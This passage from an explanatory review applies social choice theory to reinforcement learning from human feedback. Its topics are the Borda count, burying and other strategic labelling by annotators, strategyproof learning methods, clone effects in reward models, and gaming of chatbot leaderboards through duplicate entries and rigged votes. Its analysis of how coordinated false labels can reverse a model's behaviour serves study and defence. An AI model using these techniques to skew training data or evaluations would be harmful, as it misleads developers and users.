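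One comparison per person also doesn't reveal how unequal the benefits are. If half the people have exactly the opposite weights to the other half, every comparison splits evenly, whatever those weights are. With two comparisons per person, we can see which preferences the same person holds, and Ge and colleagues prove that this identifies the whole distribution of weights. A developer could then choose an answer worth 2 to everyone over one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, although both have the same expected utility.

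Another option is to ask people about three answers at once. Halpern and colleagues cite a result that, under suitable conditions, people's choices of the best of three can identify almost everything about their utilities. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related argument by Chidambaram and colleagues for replacing binary labels with ternary ones.

### Strong preferences, response times and money

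A more direct approach is to collect evidence of how strongly people care. This requires a common scale for comparing people, which each of the following proposals assumes.

The simplest way to learn how much people care is to ask whether a preference is strong. Ge and colleagues show that one such answer per person can identify the whole distribution of weights, under slightly stronger assumptions than before. This requires "strong" to mean that the utility gap exceeds the same threshold for everyone. In practice, some annotators use the word more freely than others, and anyone who wants more influence has a reason to exaggerate.

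Response times can be recorded without asking an extra question. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two answers until the balance reaches a threshold b in favour of one. The evidence drifts at a rate v, the difference in utility between the answers, so people with strong preferences tend to decide quickly. Without the times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry, and the person chooses the first answer with probability σ(2bv).

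Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time so that the weighted choice equals v on average. This lets them estimate the average utility difference when many anonymous people each make only one choice. They also estimate b from the response times, assuming it is the same for everyone. If some people are more careful than others, the method wrongly treats their caution as indifference.

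The researchers tested this on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They compared the estimated average preferences with averages of each person's separately fitted preferences, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match in direction. The match was about 0.993 without response times, which left little room for improvement, and about 0.998 with them. The method is harder to apply to chatbot answers, because people spend much of the response time reading. Standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, although recording them would take almost no effort.

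Money gives a finer scale. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. The annotators estimated that these judgments took 6–10% longer than ordinary comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum wanted to help a single developer decide which improvements matter most, not to combine different people's preferences. If one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another improves the style of two harmless answers, counting wins favours the second model by two to one.

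They trained one model on the payments and another on the choices alone, then used both to predict payments for new pairs. The first model's squared error was 56% lower. It had an advantage because only it was trained on payments, but the size of the gap suggests that Bradley-Terry scores are a poor substitute for asking people how much they care.

Payments are less suitable for comparing people because they depend on wealth as well as need. The students who most need a grant may be able to pay the least for information about it. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's payments by their standard deviation to put everyone on a similar scale. This reduces the effect of wealth, but it also removes real differences in how much people have at stake, just as the Borda count does.

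## How can voters and annotators manipulate the Borda count?

Asking people how much they care gives them a reason to exaggerate, but people can also submit dishonest rankings. Under the Borda count, voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, even if they don't think that rival is the worst. Every reasonable rule based on rankings is open to some manipulation, but the Borda count is among the most vulnerable, and it becomes more vulnerable as the number of alternatives grows. Annotators can manipulate a reward model that ranks answers by their Borda scores in the same way. However, a single annotator who sees only a few pairs usually has too little information and influence to gain much.

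### Burying a rival

When a voter insincerely ranks a strong rival low, social choice theorists call it burying. In the colour example, red beats blue by 7 points to 6. Blue's three supporters honestly rank red second and green last. If one of them swaps red and green, red loses a point and green gains one.

| Blue supporters who bury red | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 | 2 |
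| One | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Two | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 5 |

One dishonest ballot produces a tie, and two make blue win. Blue beats each of the other colours 3–2 throughout. Only the contest between red and green changes, from 5–0 to 3–2 when two people bury red.

Burying becomes more powerful as the number of alternatives, m, grows. A voter who honestly ranks the favourite first and the rival second gives the favourite a one-point lead. Moving the rival to last place increases that lead to m − 1 points. With ten alternatives, one dishonest ballot therefore gives the favourite the same lead over the rival as nine such honest ballots.

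The tactic can also backfire. If all three of blue's supporters bury red, green is only one point behind blue. Red's two supporters prefer green to blue, so they might respond by ranking green first and red second. Green would then win with 7 points to blue's 6 and red's 2, although all five people prefer red to green. Green is the Condorcet loser by their honest preferences, since it loses to both other colours, but the Borda count's guarantee against electing a Condorcet loser applies only to the ballots people submit.

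### Why no ranking rule is immune

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that manipulation is almost unavoidable. Their theorem covers rules that choose a single winner from any possible set of rankings. If at least three alternatives can win and no voter is a dictator, then for some set of voter preferences, a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

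The theorem doesn't cover every situation. With only two alternatives, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. A rule can also be immune to lying if preferences have a simple structure. Suppose people are choosing a room temperature, and everyone likes a temperature less the further it is from their ideal. If the group picks the median of the ideals, people whose ideal is above the median gain nothing by naming a higher temperature, because the median stays the same. Rules that use chance can be immune too, such as drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice.

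The theorem also does not show how often a lie would work. A rule counts as manipulable whether voters could manipulate it in one election out of a million or in every election.

### How often can a group succeed?

*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) compares rules by how often some group of voters could get a result they all prefer by misreporting their rankings. In its model, each voter holds one particular ranking with probability θ and otherwise a random ranking. Every standard rule has a threshold for θ. In a large electorate, some group can almost always manipulate the result if θ is below the threshold and almost never if θ is above it, so rules with lower thresholds are harder to manipulate.

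| Rule | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximin | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Kemeny, Nanson and Baldwin | 14% | 20% | 23% |
| Black | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Plurality | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Borda count | 25% | 50% | 73% |

We can find the Borda threshold for five candidates by adding up the points for the leader and the runner-up in the shared ranking.

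- Voters with the shared ranking make up a share θ and put the leader 1 point ahead.
- Half of the other voters also prefer the leader, by 2 points on average.
- The remaining voters prefer the runner-up. They can rank the runner-up first and the leader last, which puts the runner-up 4 points ahead.

The two sides balance when θ + 2·(1 − θ)/2 = 4·(1 − θ)/2, which gives θ = ½. For m candidates, the same calculation gives θ = (m − 2)/(m + 1), which approaches 1 as m grows. Plurality's threshold never exceeds one third, because a dishonest voter can move only one vote, however many candidates there are.

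Black's, Nanson's and Baldwin's methods also use Borda scores, but they always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one, which lowers the threshold from 73% to 25% or less with ten candidates.

Durand also tested the rules on rankings from Netflix ratings and from political elections, with 3 to 11 candidates. The order of the rules was close to the predicted order in both datasets, although manipulation was possible much less often in the political elections. In the Netflix data, groups could manipulate instant-runoff voting in fewer than 12% of cases for every number of candidates. The Borda count was about as vulnerable as Black's method with three candidates, and it became the more vulnerable of the two as more candidates ran. Veto, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places, was one of the few rules that did even worse than the Borda count with many candidates.

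These results assume that any number of voters can join the manipulating group, that they know everyone else's ballots, and that nobody on the other side responds. The Borda count looks better against small groups. *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* examines elections with three candidates and entirely random rankings. Its results imply that, among 10,000 voters, a group of fewer than about 25 is less likely to be able to manipulate the Borda count than plurality. A group of 200 or more could very probably manipulate either rule.

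*The Impact of a Coalition* (2022) reviews proofs that the probability of one voter being able to manipulate the Borda count, or any other scoring rule, shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows. Under many common rules, if rankings are random, a small group's chance of being able to manipulate the result is roughly proportional to the group's size divided by the square root of the number of voters.

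### Is a successful lie hard to find?

A single voter who knows the other ballots can easily work out which false ranking to submit, although some computer scientists had hoped this would be too hard. In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick described a greedy method that ranks the voter's favourite first and then the rivals in order, from fewest points so far to most. If this ballot doesn't make the favourite win, no other ballot will. In the colour example, the other four ballots give red 6 points, blue 4 and green 2, so a supporter of blue would rank blue first, green second and red last.

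Two manipulators with the same favourite have to coordinate their rankings. Suppose three rivals can each receive 2 more points without overtaking the favourite, and each manipulator has 2, 1 and 0 points to give them. If both manipulators rank the rivals in the same order, one rival gets 4 points and wins, but if they use opposite orders, each rival gets 2. With many rivals and different margins, choosing the rankings becomes a packing problem. Davies and colleagues proved in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (2011) that this problem is NP-hard with just two manipulators, and Betzler and colleagues proved the same independently that year.

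This hardness gives little protection in practice. It concerns the most difficult cases as the number of alternatives grows, but many elections have few alternatives. With seven alternatives, two manipulators who both put their favourite first can each order the other six in 720 ways. A computer can check all 518,400 combinations almost instantly.

Larger elections are often easy to manipulate too. *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010) introduces two greedy methods, adapted from methods for packing objects into bins and dividing jobs among processors. It concludes from their success in experiments that the Borda count "provides little defense against coalitional manipulation". *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) describes later exact algorithms, including one by Yang for two manipulators that is efficient when voters' preferences almost fit a single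 left-to-right scale.

A group can often manipulate a Borda count by having every member rank the group's favourite first and its main rival last, even if this isn't the best possible plan. Learning how other people will vote is usually harder than working out how to respond.

### Manipulation in real elections

Borda reportedly answered concerns about strategic voting by saying that his scheme was only for honest men. The French Academy of Sciences tried his method but later gave it up, partly because its members had learned to manipulate it.

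The political scientist Benjamin Reilly studied two more recent cases in the Pacific, Kiribati and Nauru. From 1979 to 2002, Kiribati's parliament used a Borda count to nominate candidates for president. Members ranked four candidates, regardless of how many stood, and gave them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. A member who left the main rival off the list, instead of ranking them second, increased the favourite's lead over that rival on the ballot from 1 point to 4. Under Nauru's rule, moving a rival from second place to last out of ten increases that lead only from 0.5 points to 0.9.

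Reilly's observations suggest that Nauru's version is harder to manipulate, as we would expect from these numbers. But the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the points, because the voters also differed. In Kiribati, the voters were a few dozen politicians who could easily agree on a plan, while in Nauru they were the general public.

### What burying does to a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have the same incentive to misreport as voters, since a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores. An annotator who compares two colours at a time can bury red by choosing green over it. Suppose some of blue's supporters do this, and the developer then trains a language model that was equally likely to give each colour. These are the fitted scores, with green's set to 0, and the resulting answers for β = 10:

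| Annotators who bury red | Red's score | Blue's score | Model answers red | Model answers blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 | 1.24 | 95% | 5% |
| One | 0.85 | 0.85 | 50% | 50% |
| Two | 0.27 | 0.54 | 6% | 93% |

Two people's false answers to one question almost completely reverse the model's behaviour. A developer who investigated blue's sudden success by checking the comparisons involving blue would find nothing wrong, because the false labels are all on comparisons between red and green, where they look like ordinary disagreement.

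Whether the lie helps depends on how strongly the developer trains the language model. Suppose a supporter of blue values blue at 2, red at 1 and green at 0, and is the only person who buries red. With β = 10, the expected value to them of the model's answer rises from about 1.05 to 1.5. With β = 1, it falls slightly, from 1.27 to 1.24, because the model gives green more often.

A simpler rule shows why weak training discourages burying. Suppose the developer picked each colour with probability proportional to its Borda score, which is 7/15 for red, 6/15 for blue and 2/15 for green. Burying red would then move a probability of 1/15 from red to green and leave blue's chance unchanged, so a supporter of blue who prefers red to green would be worse off. Burying works when the colour with the highest score always or nearly always wins, because a small loss for red can then give blue the victory.

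Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove a related result that seems to contradict the burying example. They show that RLHF on pooled labels can be strategyproof, meaning that nobody ever gains by lying. They assume that:

- each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features
- annotators always choose the answer they prefer
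- the same comparisons come up in training and in use, equally often
- the finished model chooses between two answers at random, using the probabilities that it learned

Under these conditions, people care about how often each answer wins on average, and burying red only shifts some of red's wins to green. The result doesn't cover the case where burying helps, which is when a developer has strongly trained a chatbot to give the highest-scoring of many answers.

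### Can a learning method make honesty the best policy?

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study methods that estimate each annotator's preferences separately before combining them. They also assume that utilities are weighted sums of features, and they show that two existing methods reward lying. One of these methods chooses the answer with the highest total utility. Suppose one annotator cares only about detail and another only about humour:

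| | Detail | Humour | Total if both are honest | Total if the first claims to dislike humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Answer B | ¾ | 0 | ¾ | ¾ |

If both annotators are honest, the method chooses A, which is worth ½ to the first annotator. If the first annotator pretends to dislike humour as much as they like detail, the method chooses B, which is worth ¾ to them. This is much like burying, since the annotator pretends to dislike A's main strength.

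In the worst-case example, a single annotator can make the result almost worthless to everyone else by claiming to care enormously about a feature that nobody really cares about and that only their preferred answer has. The annotator gains almost nothing from the lie. But the example relies on one person claiming a preference as strong as everybody else's combined. The Borda count gives no extra weight to strong preferences, so an annotator who supplies 1% of the labels on each pair can change only 1% of the votes.

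Complete protection against lying can greatly reduce total utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best possible total. Suppose five people each have a different favourite worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, while a compromise is worth nearly 1 to everybody. Choosing the compromise gives a total of almost 5. A strategyproof method has to follow one person's preferences, choose between two answers fixed in advance, or pick one of these procedures at random. Following any one person gives a total of only about 1.

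They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof, Pessimistic Median of MLEs. MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. The method works in three steps:

1. Estimate how much each annotator values each feature, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

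The median resists exaggeration here for the same reason as in the temperature example. An annotator whose weight on detail is already above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating how much they like detail. If the weights were known exactly, nobody could gain by lying. Estimation errors make a small gain possible, but its upper limit falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per annotator, so quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves that limit.

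The proof assumes that the developer can adjust every feature independently. This is unrealistic for many features of text, since a more detailed answer is usually longer too. The developer must also know who gave each label and collect many labels from each person.

The median can also fail to reflect the interests of a minority with much at stake. In the college example, switching from essay tips to grant information means each wealthier student loses 2 units of utility and each poorer student gains 14. The average student gains 1.2, but the median student loses 2. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that their method approaches the best average result as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. That holds only if the median weights approach the average ones, and here they would still differ even if more students were surveyed.

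Wojtowicz and colleagues focus on random dictatorship, which picks one person at random for each question and answers as that person would. For the colours, it would choose blue 60% of the time and red 40%. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's preferences matter only when that person is picked, and then telling the truth gets them their favourite. The developer doesn't need a separate model for each person. They prove that a single model's random choices can match the average effect of the lottery, exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

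Random dictatorship gives less to people with strong needs than maximising average utility would. In the college example, it would offer essay tips 80% of the time and grant information 20% of the time. Its average utility would be 6.24, slightly better than the Borda winner's 6 but well below the 7.2 from always giving grant information. In the worst case, when most people have a weak preference and a few have a very strong opposite one, the average result can be worse than a coin toss. Random dictatorship would also give a harmful answer 1% of the time if 1% of people wanted it.

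The losses were smaller on real data. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested random dictatorship on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving cars and chatbot answers, and in all four cases it lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which factors counted in an option's favour but differed in how much they cared. Their preferences conflicted more over the chatbot answers, and some of the 2,387 annotators in that dataset would have been better off if the model had chosen at random between the two answers.

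Other researchers have designed payments that reward honest labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical.

### How much can one annotator gain?

To bury a rival, voters need to know which alternative threatens their favourite. An annotator who sees only red and green may not know that blue is an option, or that red is its main rival. Falsely labelling green as better than red on a guess is risky, because it helps green, which may be the annotator's least favourite answer. An annotator who knows nothing about the other comparisons does best by answering honestly.

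*Lie on the Fly* (Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2019) simulated voters who had a little more information. A voting centre worked out the Borda winner by asking one voter at a time to compare two alternatives, and told that voter which alternatives could still win. The voters lied whenever a lie might help them and could not hurt them. For example, a voter whose first choice could no longer win might rank their second choice above it, to help the second choice beat their third.

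The simulated voters' preferences came from four sets of real rankings, covering sushi, T-shirts and two lists of university courses. On average, the voters lied in 0.3% to 0.5% of their answers. When the centre chose its questions at random, lying changed the winner in 9% of elections with the sushi data, 11% and 13% with the course data, and 16% with the T-shirt data. This is a large effect for so few false answers, although Naamani-Dery and colleagues consider it low.

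The centre could reduce lying by asking voters, where possible, to compare two alternatives that could both still win. Voters in this model never misreport the order of such a pair, because doing so could help elect the one they like less. However, the centre sometimes had to ask more questions as a result.

Annotators for language models usually know less than these voters. Nobody tells them which answers are close to winning, and each of them contributes a small part of the data. Suppose 1,000 annotators have the same mix of preferences as the five people in the colour example, and all of them label every pair. An annotator who buries red lowers its average win rate from 0.7 to 0.6995, while blue's remains 0.6. To produce a tie, 200 annotators, a third of blue's supporters, would have to do this. Most paid annotators probably have more to gain from working quickly than from trying to influence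 the model.

An organised group is more likely to succeed than annotators acting alone, because its members can agree on a target in advance and give the same kind of false label on many related prompts. A reward model will then generalise from those labels to new prompts. The members don't need to know every other vote if they know roughly what most people prefer.

Public leaderboards that rank chatbots by visitors' votes are easier targets, because anyone can vote and the current ranking is visible. Hiding the models' names helps only if voters can't recognise a model by its style. Researchers simulated attacks on recorded votes and found that a few hundred rigged votes could be enough to raise a model's rank. Some of those votes were on comparisons between two other models, which can help a third model just as the false labels about red and green helped blue.

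## How do added or duplicated answers change the result?

Adding alternatives can change the winner of a Borda count even if everyone votes honestly. An alternative gains on its rivals when slightly worse versions of it are added, so a side can win by entering more versions than its opponents. Standard reward models have the same weakness, which matters in practice because language models often produce many answers with nearly the same meaning. Giving similar answers less weight helps, but the result then depends on how the developer measures similarity. On leaderboards that rank AI models, extra entries can move a model by several places, partly through this effect and partly through luck.

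### Winning by entering more alternatives

In voting theory, alternatives are clones if no voter ranks any other alternative between them. Red and green are clones in the colour example, where two people rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. Clones usually hurt each other under plurality voting by splitting first places, but they can help each other under the Borda count.

With only red and blue in the contest, blue wins by 3 points to 2. Now suppose red's side enters k shades of green, and everyone ranks them all directly below red. Each green gives red 5 points, because all five people prefer red to it. It gives blue only 3, from blue's own supporters. The totals are:

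red = 5k + 2, blue = 3k + 3

| Greens entered | Red | Blue | Share preferring red to blue, as a reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 58% |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | 68% |
| 5 | 27 | 18 | 83% |
| 10 | 52 | 33 | 91% |

The true share is 40% in every row, but a standard reward model fitted to all these comparisons predicts this contest less and less accurately because the contests with green outnumber it.

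Each green adds 2 points to red's score relative to blue's, one for each of red's supporters. Blue's side could respond with its own clones, each adding 3 points to blue's score relative to red's. If every clone is ranked just below its side's main candidate, red's lead over blue is 2 times the number of entries on red's side, minus 3 times the number on blue's side. By the same arithmetic, 1% of voters could defeat the other 99% if they entered 100 alternatives and the other side entered only one.

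Entering candidates to help another candidate is called strategic nomination. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues note in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) that Reilly also found it in Kiribati's elections. In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman proposed independence of clones, a condition that rules out the practice. It requires that removing one of a group of clones not change whether the group wins or, if the group loses, which other candidate wins. The condition covers only clones, while independence of irrelevant alternatives covers any third option.

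This tactic works only if voters agree that the clones are worse than red. Voters would split evenly between red and an exact copy of it, so red would gain 2½ points. Blue would gain 3 points from beating the copy, which would put red further behind.

### When a language model supplies the rivals

Developers rarely add clones on purpose, but clones can still appear because the answers usually come from a language model. Halpern and colleagues explain that such a model tends to produce a few kinds of answer, each in many versions that differ in wording, order or length. The number of versions of each answer that annotators see depends on how the developer samples and filters them.

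In the colours example, suppose the developer draws both answers in every comparison from the language model, and a share g of the model's answers are green. Against green, red's win rate is 100% and blue's is 60%, a difference of 40 points. Against red or blue, red's win rate is 10 points lower than blue's, if an answer's comparison with itself counts as half a win. Red therefore scores higher than blue if 40g > 10(1 − g), which is when more than 20% of the answers are green. With the same human preferences, blue wins if the model gives green 15% of the time, and red wins if it gives green 25% of the time.

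Training itself changes the pool of answers. After strong training, the model in the colour example almost never answers green. If the developer then collects new comparisons of this model's answers, blue scores higher than red, because comparisons with green no longer raise red's score.

A win rate against a pool of the model's own answers measures how often people would prefer an answer to what the model would otherwise have said, which may be what a developer wants to know. But this score depends on the model as well as on people's preferences, so it isn't a general measure of what people like.

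### What should a near-copy change?

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) adapts independence of clones to reward learning. It describes each answer by a list of numerical features and calls two answers approximate clones if their features are very close. It also assumes that people value similar answers similarly. Red and green are clones in Tideman's sense because they are neighbours on every ballot, but they are not approximate clones because all five people prefer red. Ten similar shades of green would be approximate clones of each other.

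A learning method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one has only small effects:

- the two similar answers get scores within δ of each other
- no existing answer's score changes by more than δ

The definition compares datasets whose win shares match the whole population's, because extra votes can otherwise help reduce noise. It is stricter than Tideman's condition in one respect, since it requires all the scores to stay nearly the same, not just the winner.

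Standard reward learning fails this test even when the new answer is an exact copy. In a counterexample from Procaccia and colleagues, a beats b in 64% of comparisons, b beats c in 64%, and c beats a in 55%. If we add up each answer's win shares and count a comparison with itself as one half, a comes first with 1.59, ahead of b with 1.50 and c with 1.41. Adding a copy of c raises a's total by 0.45 and b's by 0.64, so b now leads by 2.14 to 2.04. The reward model's order of a and b must therefore reverse, which means at least one of their scores has to change by some definite amount. Choosing a smaller ε can't prevent this, because the copy is at distance zero from c.

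A developer can merge the votes for exact copies of an answer before training. Near-copies are harder to handle because similarity is a matter of degree, so any cut-off for merging would be arbitrary.

### Giving crowded answers less weight

Procaccia and colleagues propose a weighted loss. The weight w of an answer is the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the pool. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. They prove that the resulting model ranks answers by a weighted win rate:

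weighted win rate of y = sum over z of w(z) · P(y beats z)

This is still a Borda count, but a rival answer counts for less when many other answers are close to it. We can also see it as an estimate of what the model would learn from comparing every possible answer, using the nearest answer in the pool in place of each missing one.

Their example has three answers in a square. Suppose the sides of the square measure detail and politeness, each from 0 to 1. We then add a near-copy of one of the answers, C.

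| Answer | Detail | Politeness | Weight | Weight with the near-copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| Near-copy of C | 0.9 | 1 | – | 0.395 |

B's region is the quarter of the square where detail is above one half and politeness is below it. A and C split the rest equally. Adding a near-copy of C raises the combined weight of C and its copy from 0.375 to 0.42. Without weighting, their share of the pool would have risen from one third to one half.

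The near-copy gets almost all of C's weight because it lies on the inner side of C, next to more empty space. This shift in weight hardly affects the scores, since people prefer any given answer to C about as often as they prefer it to the near-copy. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is robust to approximate clones, as long as people's preferences change gradually with the features.

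If red, blue and the greens each represent a third of the possible answers in the colour example, the reward model would make almost the same predictions with ten near-identical greens as with one. It would still predict that 58% of people prefer red to blue, because weighting removes the effect of the extra greens but not of the first. Red wins whenever the greens together have more than a fifth of the weight.

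The outcome therefore depends on the developer's choice of features, distance measure, and range of possible answers. The features usually come from an embedding, a list of numbers that another model computes from the text. Two medical answers that recommend 5 and 50 milligrams of a drug could have nearly identical embeddings but very different value to a patient, which would violate the assumption behind the proof. Halpern and colleagues note that developers using this method have to specify when two answers count as close, instead of having to find duplicates.

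Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, propose a weighting that aims to give similar items similar weights, which the table shows the first method does not do. They link all items closer than some threshold, group items with exactly the same links, and give each group an equal share of the weight to divide among its members. They average over many thresholds to avoid having to choose one. The method limits the total weight a cluster of copies can gain, however many copies there are. They designed it mainly for social media feeds, where a campaign can post thousands of versions of one claim. It works with any measure of distance, and they say platforms should choose the measure transparently.

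### A test with descriptions of Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tried their weighted loss on answers to a single request, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote short descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also played the annotators. There were three types of annotator:

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
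| 30% | food | romance | art |
| 30% | art | food | romance |

The researchers made two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. In the first, each answer's topic was equally likely to be food, art or romance. The second added restaurants as a fourth topic, so about half the answers were about eating. They trained small neural networks on embeddings of the answers and averaged the results of 20 runs.

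With the standard loss, descriptions of romance scored highest on average on the first dataset, and descriptions of art scored highest on the second. We would expect this from the win rates. If annotators always followed their stated tastes, romance would win 53% of its comparisons on the first dataset and art 50%. On the second, romance would fall to 50% and art would rise to 55%, because 70% of annotators prefer art to food and only 40% prefer romance to food. With the weighted loss, each topic's average score was roughly the same on both datasets.

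The experiment shows that the problem still occurs, and the remedy still works, in a setting closer to real training, where each text appears in only one comparison. It doesn't show how often the problem occurs, because the annotators' tastes form the same kind of cycle as in the proof. Procaccia and colleagues also acknowledge that real descriptions of Paris would probably mix the topics.

The range of possible answers was also somewhat arbitrary. The main test used a cube with well over a thousand dimensions, and much of that cube may not correspond to any sensible description of Paris. The researchers repeated the test with a range closer to the actual answers, and romance again came first on both datasets.

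### Extra chances on a leaderboard

The alternatives can also be whole AI models. Arena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, fits Bradley-Terry scores to visitors' votes between pairs of models. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Arena picks the pairs that should reduce uncertainty most, then weights the votes to correct for the uneven sampling. The weighting makes every listed model count about equally as an opponent, so the choice of which models to list can affect the ranking, as in a Borda count.

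A developer can also gain from extra entries through luck alone. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, prove this for voters whose choices all follow one Bradley-Terry model, so there is no disagreement to exploit. Each copy collects its own votes, so its score has its own random error, and the developer benefits from whichever copy scores highest. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one company enters five copies and the others still enter one model each, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

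Scores on Arena are close enough for duplicates to matter. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the top model won only 58% of its votes against the 20th-place model. They simulated new votes, treating the published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true ones, and found that some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. Gains were larger on specialised leaderboards such as the one for coding, which had at most 30 votes per pair of models.

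In a small real test reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, where several of them work. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of this size is expected by chance. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

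Singh and colleagues were mainly concerned about private testing, which let some companies try several versions and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. They recommend publishing every score and limiting how many versions a company can test at once.

Hays and colleagues suggest asking each company to rank its own models in advance. A model's final score is the lowest of its own estimate and those of the models its company ranked above it. If a company enters two copies, the second can't finish ahead of the first, so a lucky result for the second doesn't help the company. A company might rank its models wrongly, so one version of the method applies the correction only when the margins of error overlap.

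### Adding the right rival

More votes would remove luck, but a developer could still gain by adding a model that its competitors do relatively badly against, as green helps red. Fleisig and colleagues tested this on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. For each model, they looked for the one whose copies would help it most, then added ten copies with the same results as the original. Most models gained one to seven places, and the largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th.

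These figures probably overstate what a real attacker could achieve. The data contain only about 70 votes per pair on average, so some of the apparent weaknesses are due to chance. Copying a model's record multiplies these chance results, whereas real copies would collect new votes. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, and Fleisig and colleagues expect that changing a model's rank there would take more manipulation.

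They also found that leaving out one family of related models already on the list, such as all the Claude models, moved remaining models by up to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random explained some of these shifts but not all.

Votes between related models do differ from votes between other pairs, in a way that could help the models' developers. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry scores predict, which turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. Voters seem to judge near-copies on the few details that differ, so they agree more often about which one is better. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of votes that weren't ties, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. This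 is a mild form of the pattern in the colour example, where everyone prefers red to green.

However, correcting for it barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so close relatives don't seem to distort Arena's ranking much at present. Bakshi and colleagues didn't test what deliberately chosen extra entries would do.

Duplicated prompts can distort a ranking too. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that added up to 1,000 near-copies of prompts chosen to count against one of Google's Gemini models. The Elo ratings, which work much like Bradley-Terry scores, became more skewed with each addition. A rating method designed to ignore exact copies was much less affected.

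A leaderboard's simplest defence is to refuse many similar models at once. Fleisig and colleagues also tried giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models, an idea they took from Nauru's points system. Under Nauru's rule, red would need three greens instead of one to beat blue. On the Arena data, their version cut the largest possible gain from 15 places to 8 but raised the average gain from 2.74 to 2.81.

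## Would another aggregation rule serve human feedback better?

Developers can correct one weakness of the Borda count by weighting or refusing near-copies, or they can use a different rule. The main alternative is the maximal lottery, which chooses among answers at random with calculated probabilities and always picks blue in the colour example. Its worst-case guarantee for average utility is up to twice as good as the Borda count's, and developers can train towards it with Nash learning from human feedback. But it has other faults, the training is more complicated, and most of the evidence for it comes from theorems and very small experiments.

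### A game of picking colours

In a hypothetical game, two players each secretly pick a colour. The five people from the colour example then vote between the two picks, and each player scores the votes for their own colour minus the votes for the other.

| Your pick | Opponent picks red | Opponent picks blue | Opponent picks green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | −1 | +5 |
| Blue | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Green | −5 | −1 | 0 |

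A player who always picks blue never loses, and on average beats anyone who sometimes picks another colour. Red's 5–0 win over green decides the Borda count, but it doesn't matter here because a sensible opponent never picks green.

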